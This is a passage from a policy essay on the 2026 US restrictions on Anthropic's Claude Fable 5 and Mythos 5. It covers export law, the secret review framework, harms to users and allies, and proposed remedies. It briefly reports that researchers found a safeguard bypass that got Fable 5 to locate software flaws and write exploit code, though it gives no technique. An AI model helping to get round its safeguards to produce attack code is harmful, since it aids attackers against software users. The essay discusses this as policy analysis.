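To decide among these readings, researchers would need to know what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been freely available in April. The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, a nearly equal model that OpenAI offered to the public that spring. No catastrophe followed, but OpenAI kept its safeguards in place, so the release is better evidence about offering a filtered closed model than about publishing weights.

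Researchers could make a smaller comparison, between flaws that maintainers patched early and equally serious ones that were left unpatched for longer. For each finding in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the flaw but lets others confirm later what Anthropic already knew. Once the details of a flaw are public, researchers can therefore check whether attackers were using it between its discovery and its repair.

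If attackers independently found and used many of the flaws still waiting for a patch, the early repairs probably prevented attacks. The head start mattered little for this software if attackers used almost none of them. There might be just enough cases to tell which happened. At the rate VulnCheck observed, attackers would exploit about 20 of the 4,458 flaws that were unpatched in November, or about 40 if waiting doubled the risk.

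Researchers would have to count only attacks that began before Anthropic published the details, because publishing them encourages attacks. They would also miss attacks that nobody noticed. The ledger covers only open-source software, so for a fuller answer, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco would have to publish when they found each flaw with Mythos Preview, when they repaired it and when their customers installed the repair.

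## Who decides, and what it costs those who are shut out

Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. In June 2026 the US government also began deciding who gets access. It first offered to review new models, and ten days later it closed two of them to foreigners. That restriction is the clearest case so far of a government withdrawing a frontier model that the public was already using.

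### The executive order of June 2

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of AI models. Officials would develop a classified test of how well the models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, would then decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with anyone else, and would work with officials to choose the first outside users.

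The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. The legal-policy journal Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one unless it relied on an existing statute or got a new one from Congress. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, says an earlier version allowed 90 days for the review. It also notes that the order's 30 days end when the developer's selected partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer.

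Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, before any of this existed.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department saying the company would need a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so in principle they could have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address in Ohio does not show whether a customer has a green card. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone.

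| From | Who could use Claude Fable 5 | Who could use Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | US organisations that officials had approved |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | The same US organisations, while Anthropic sought approval for others |

The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

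The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI official. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

Other explanations rest on press reports. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that five more companies helped find the bypass, and that the bypass unlocked the restricted model's full hacking abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

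On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public model, remained unavailable. On June 30 he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The German broadcaster DW, citing Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

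By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It is hard to say whether the public became any safer as a result. If weaker models could do the same work, the order barely reduced the risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, while the government did not publish its evidence.

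### Whether using a model is an export

Export law lets the U.S. Commerce Department restrict what leaves the country. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". People disagree about whether a company releases technology when it lets a foreigner type a question into a model and read the answer.

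Commerce cited two provisions. One allows it to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That is a strange basis for a rule that also covers a Canadian lawyer, though it would fit a fear of Chinese spies. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better, but it still doesn't settle what counts as an export.

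The model's weights are plainly technology, so giving them to a foreign engineer at Anthropic probably counts as a release. An ordinary user, however, never receives the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring such use under the law. The bill suggests that legislators thought the power was missing, although a bill can also clarify a power that already exists.

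The government could reply that distillation from a model's answers slowly releases its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make giving access to a model one either.

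Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers another theory, in which the models' answers are themselves the technology, as working attack code might be. This would support a rule about dangerous answers, but the letter named the two models and did not distinguish attack code from harmless answers. He called the government's authority plausible but uncertain. That seems right for the weights and perhaps for some outputs, but it overstates the legal case for a worldwide ban on all foreign use.

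### Where the lawsuit and the review stand

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, which makes AI software for litigation, sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the court to cancel the order. Legion had been building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada, who could no longer use the model. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers a model running in the cloud. It also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some emergency economic powers.

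No court appears to have ruled on the case. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a judge may decide that there is nothing left to settle. Commerce could then use the same theory again without any court having tested it. A future challenger would also struggle to win, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review. Roughly, the challenger has to show that officials lacked the power, not just that they used it badly.

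Officials finished the voluntary review framework by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but did not publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AISI, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

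Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed sources. They told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, defines neither term clearly, and excludes open models. If so, the review covers models that developers can still correct after release, but not open models, which nobody can recall. A review of an American open-weight model could do much good only in the weeks before publication.

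*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only, which is hard to dispute after June. A developer that declines a review must expect that officials may use export law instead, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol that month because the administration asked it to.

The arrangement may not last in this form. After the Democrats' victories in November's elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to expect more investigations by Congress and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Companies that take this advice may offer the government less than Anthropic did in June.

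### Interrupted users and doubtful allies

Legion complained that every day of the ban disrupted its product and operations. The harm to most users was probably modest, though, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only a little over three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Withdrawing a model that people had relied on for a year would do far more damage. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers had no contractual remedy and that ordinary continuity plans do not cover such a case, because the supplier cannot fix a withdrawal that the law requires.

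OpenAI's customers also went without a new model that June, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they had never had access to it. The sudden interruption therefore came from how Commerce acted, and a restriction before release would have avoided it.

It is harder to tell how much of allies' loss of trust came from the restriction itself and how much from the way it was imposed. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, compared Washington's position to Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz, and thought that many countries might accept weaker models in return for independence. An order with notice, reasons and exemptions for allies would have alarmed them less. But American control over GPS led other countries to build rival systems even without a sudden shutdown, so these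 measures would not remove the worry entirely.

Several critics expect Chinese developers to benefit. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. They also note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the ban and advertised it as free of borders.

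Neither fact shows that the order caused a shift. Most of the rise on OpenRouter must have come before June 12, since the figures were published on July 1, and OpenRouter's customers have already chosen to shop around. Z.ai can't have trained a model so soon after the order either. The order did give Chinese companies a good sales argument, but their customers would still depend on a foreign government. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future weights, though a country would keep any model it had already downloaded.

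Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks American AI companies out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. This overstates the problem, since many foreign-born employees are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Still, Rozenshtein noted that the order might have kept out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

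### Defenders outside the approved list

The order also cut off the vetted defenders who were using Mythos 5 to protect software. American defenders had to wait two weeks to regain access. On June 30, Anthropic was still asking for permission to readmit the international members of Glasswing.

Woodward and Rogoyski think that access to the best models is becoming part of national defence. They cite a Google AI agent that found a critical flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program, in July 2025. Only attackers had known of the flaw, and the agent found it in time for it to be fixed. A country whose enemies have such tools and whose defenders do not is as exposed as a small hospital with old computers. They acknowledge that the danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failings still explain most successful attacks.

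Any gated release, however well run, leaves some defenders waiting, but nationality is an unusually poor way to choose which ones. As written, the June rule excluded a hospital's security team in Leeds but left an American criminal free to use the same model.

### A widening gap between companies and the public

In May, the policy writer Leicht described in *Cut Off* how access might eventually work. Security agencies would get a new model first, then trusted American companies, then firms that could pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get it months later, perhaps only inside limited products, when the next model was already going through the same stages.

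Anthropic released version 5 in June and version 5.2 on November 9, with 5.1 in between, which is a new version about every 76 days. If each version had spent 30 days in government review and another 30 with selected partners, the public would have been using an older version than the company and its partners for 60 of every 76 days, or about four fifths of the time. With the review alone, it would have been about two fifths.

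Unequal access would leave people outside the companies with less experience of the newest systems when they judge what the companies and officials say about them. It would also give companies with access better tools than their competitors. Secrecy gives them a further advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, but most open-source developers did not get a preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the public did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

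Leicht also saw a conflict of interest at the NSA. Part of the agency's work is to exploit software flaws that the developers don't know about, so it would like to learn which of these a new model can find before anyone fixes them. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. That doesn't mean the agency will delay a release for this reason, but outsiders couldn't easily tell if it did.

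Officials could also use their power against a company they dislike. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called this "unlawful retaliation". In a parallel case, a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider. These rulings concern military purchasing, so they can't show why Commerce acted in June, but they explain why many people doubted its motives when it gave no reasons.

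Restriction accounts for only part of the gap. Every answer from a large model uses scarce computing power, and Leicht expects developers to ration their best models for that reason too. Better security rules would not relieve that shortage.

### Why someone must be able to block a release

Many critics of the June order still want the government to have this power. Anthropic itself supported it on the day it received the letter, provided that Congress set up a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. A developer that decides alone is judging its own product with revenue at stake. If Sacks's account is correct, Anthropic kept selling a model after officials had warned it of a serious flaw.

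Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, distinguishes two tests that officials might apply. They could ask how much risk a model adds beyond existing models, or act whenever it has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, officials using the first test would probably not have restricted Fable 5, whereas the second could cover nearly every frontier model.

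Hoefer's serious argument for the second test is that a government that waits for proof may act too late to stop an ability from spreading. This is more convincing for open weights than for a closed service like Fable 5, though fixing a hole in a closed service does not take back what attackers have already extracted. Hoefer also warns that officials may drift towards the second test because it doesn't require them to know what every rival model can do.

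James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, thought the alarm was exaggerated. He accepted that AI creates real cyber risks, but said that at least four other countries had hacking abilities close to America's, and that officials should have released some evidence if they had any. His demand for evidence is reasonable, but his point about other countries has little bearing on criminals, who might gain more from an unguarded model than a foreign intelligence service would.

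China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI model to the public. More than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that review is compatible with rapid progress, and it is decent evidence. But the Chinese rules also control what models may output, so they equally show how a power to block releases can serve political ends.

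### Comparing the remedies

| Cost | Where it mainly comes from | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Users lose a model they already rely on | The way officials acted | Review before release, notice, a narrower order |
| Developers cannot tell which model is next | The way officials acted | Published criteria |
| Suspicion of favouritism or revenge | The way officials acted | A statute and an independent appeal |
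| Allies doubt American suppliers | Both | Notice and guaranteed access |
| Filters refuse harmless requests | Restriction itself | Better filters, identity checks |
| Unlisted defenders and researchers wait | Restriction itself | Wider and faster vetting |
| The public uses older models than the companies | Restriction itself, and scarce computing | Time limits, more data centres |

Publishing the criteria for restrictions would be the easiest improvement. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, already examines frontier models, but as Hoefer observed in June, there is no public standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Officials can keep the test questions secret, so that developers don't train on them, and still publish the consequences of failing.

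Anthropic has proposed a scale for grading safeguard bypasses and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Bypasses would be scored on how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first two. These criteria are sensible, but the companies that would have to withdraw their products shouldn't be the only ones designing the scale.

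A statute would give the power a clear source. It would also avoid bypassing normal lawmaking, which Kapoor and Narayanan count as one mark of an extraordinary intervention. But much depends on what the statute contains. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce authority over remote use, which would make an order like June's easier to defend in court but no fairer. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the federal cybersecurity agency order AI companies to build in a way to slow or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. A shutdown power is useful in an emergency, but it needs separate rules on when officials may use it.

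The June 2 order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue if a 30-day review lasted 90 days. A judge cleared to see classified evidence could hear appeals quickly in closed session. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with senior officials for two and a half weeks. A small company without such contacts would need an appeal far more, and so would customers like Legion, who had no part in the negotiations.

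An emergency order could also lapse after a fixed time unless officials justified it to a reviewer. Under a 14-day limit, Fable 5 would have returned on June 26, only five days before it did. Such a limit would help most when the government feels less pressure to settle. It would also give officials a reason to look for a narrower measure from the start, such as blocking one kind of request, which is how the June dispute ended.

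Guaranteed access for allies is the hardest remedy to make credible, since a president who sees an emergency may ignore a promise. Leicht suggests that allies offer cheap energy and sites for American data centres in exchange for contracts that guarantee access to the best models. An American company that cut off its host could then lose power to its data centre there, so it would lobby Washington against an export ban. This might work for Norway or Japan. A poor country with little electricity to spare has nothing comparable to offer, and its hospitals would still depend on whichever open-weight model they could afford to run.
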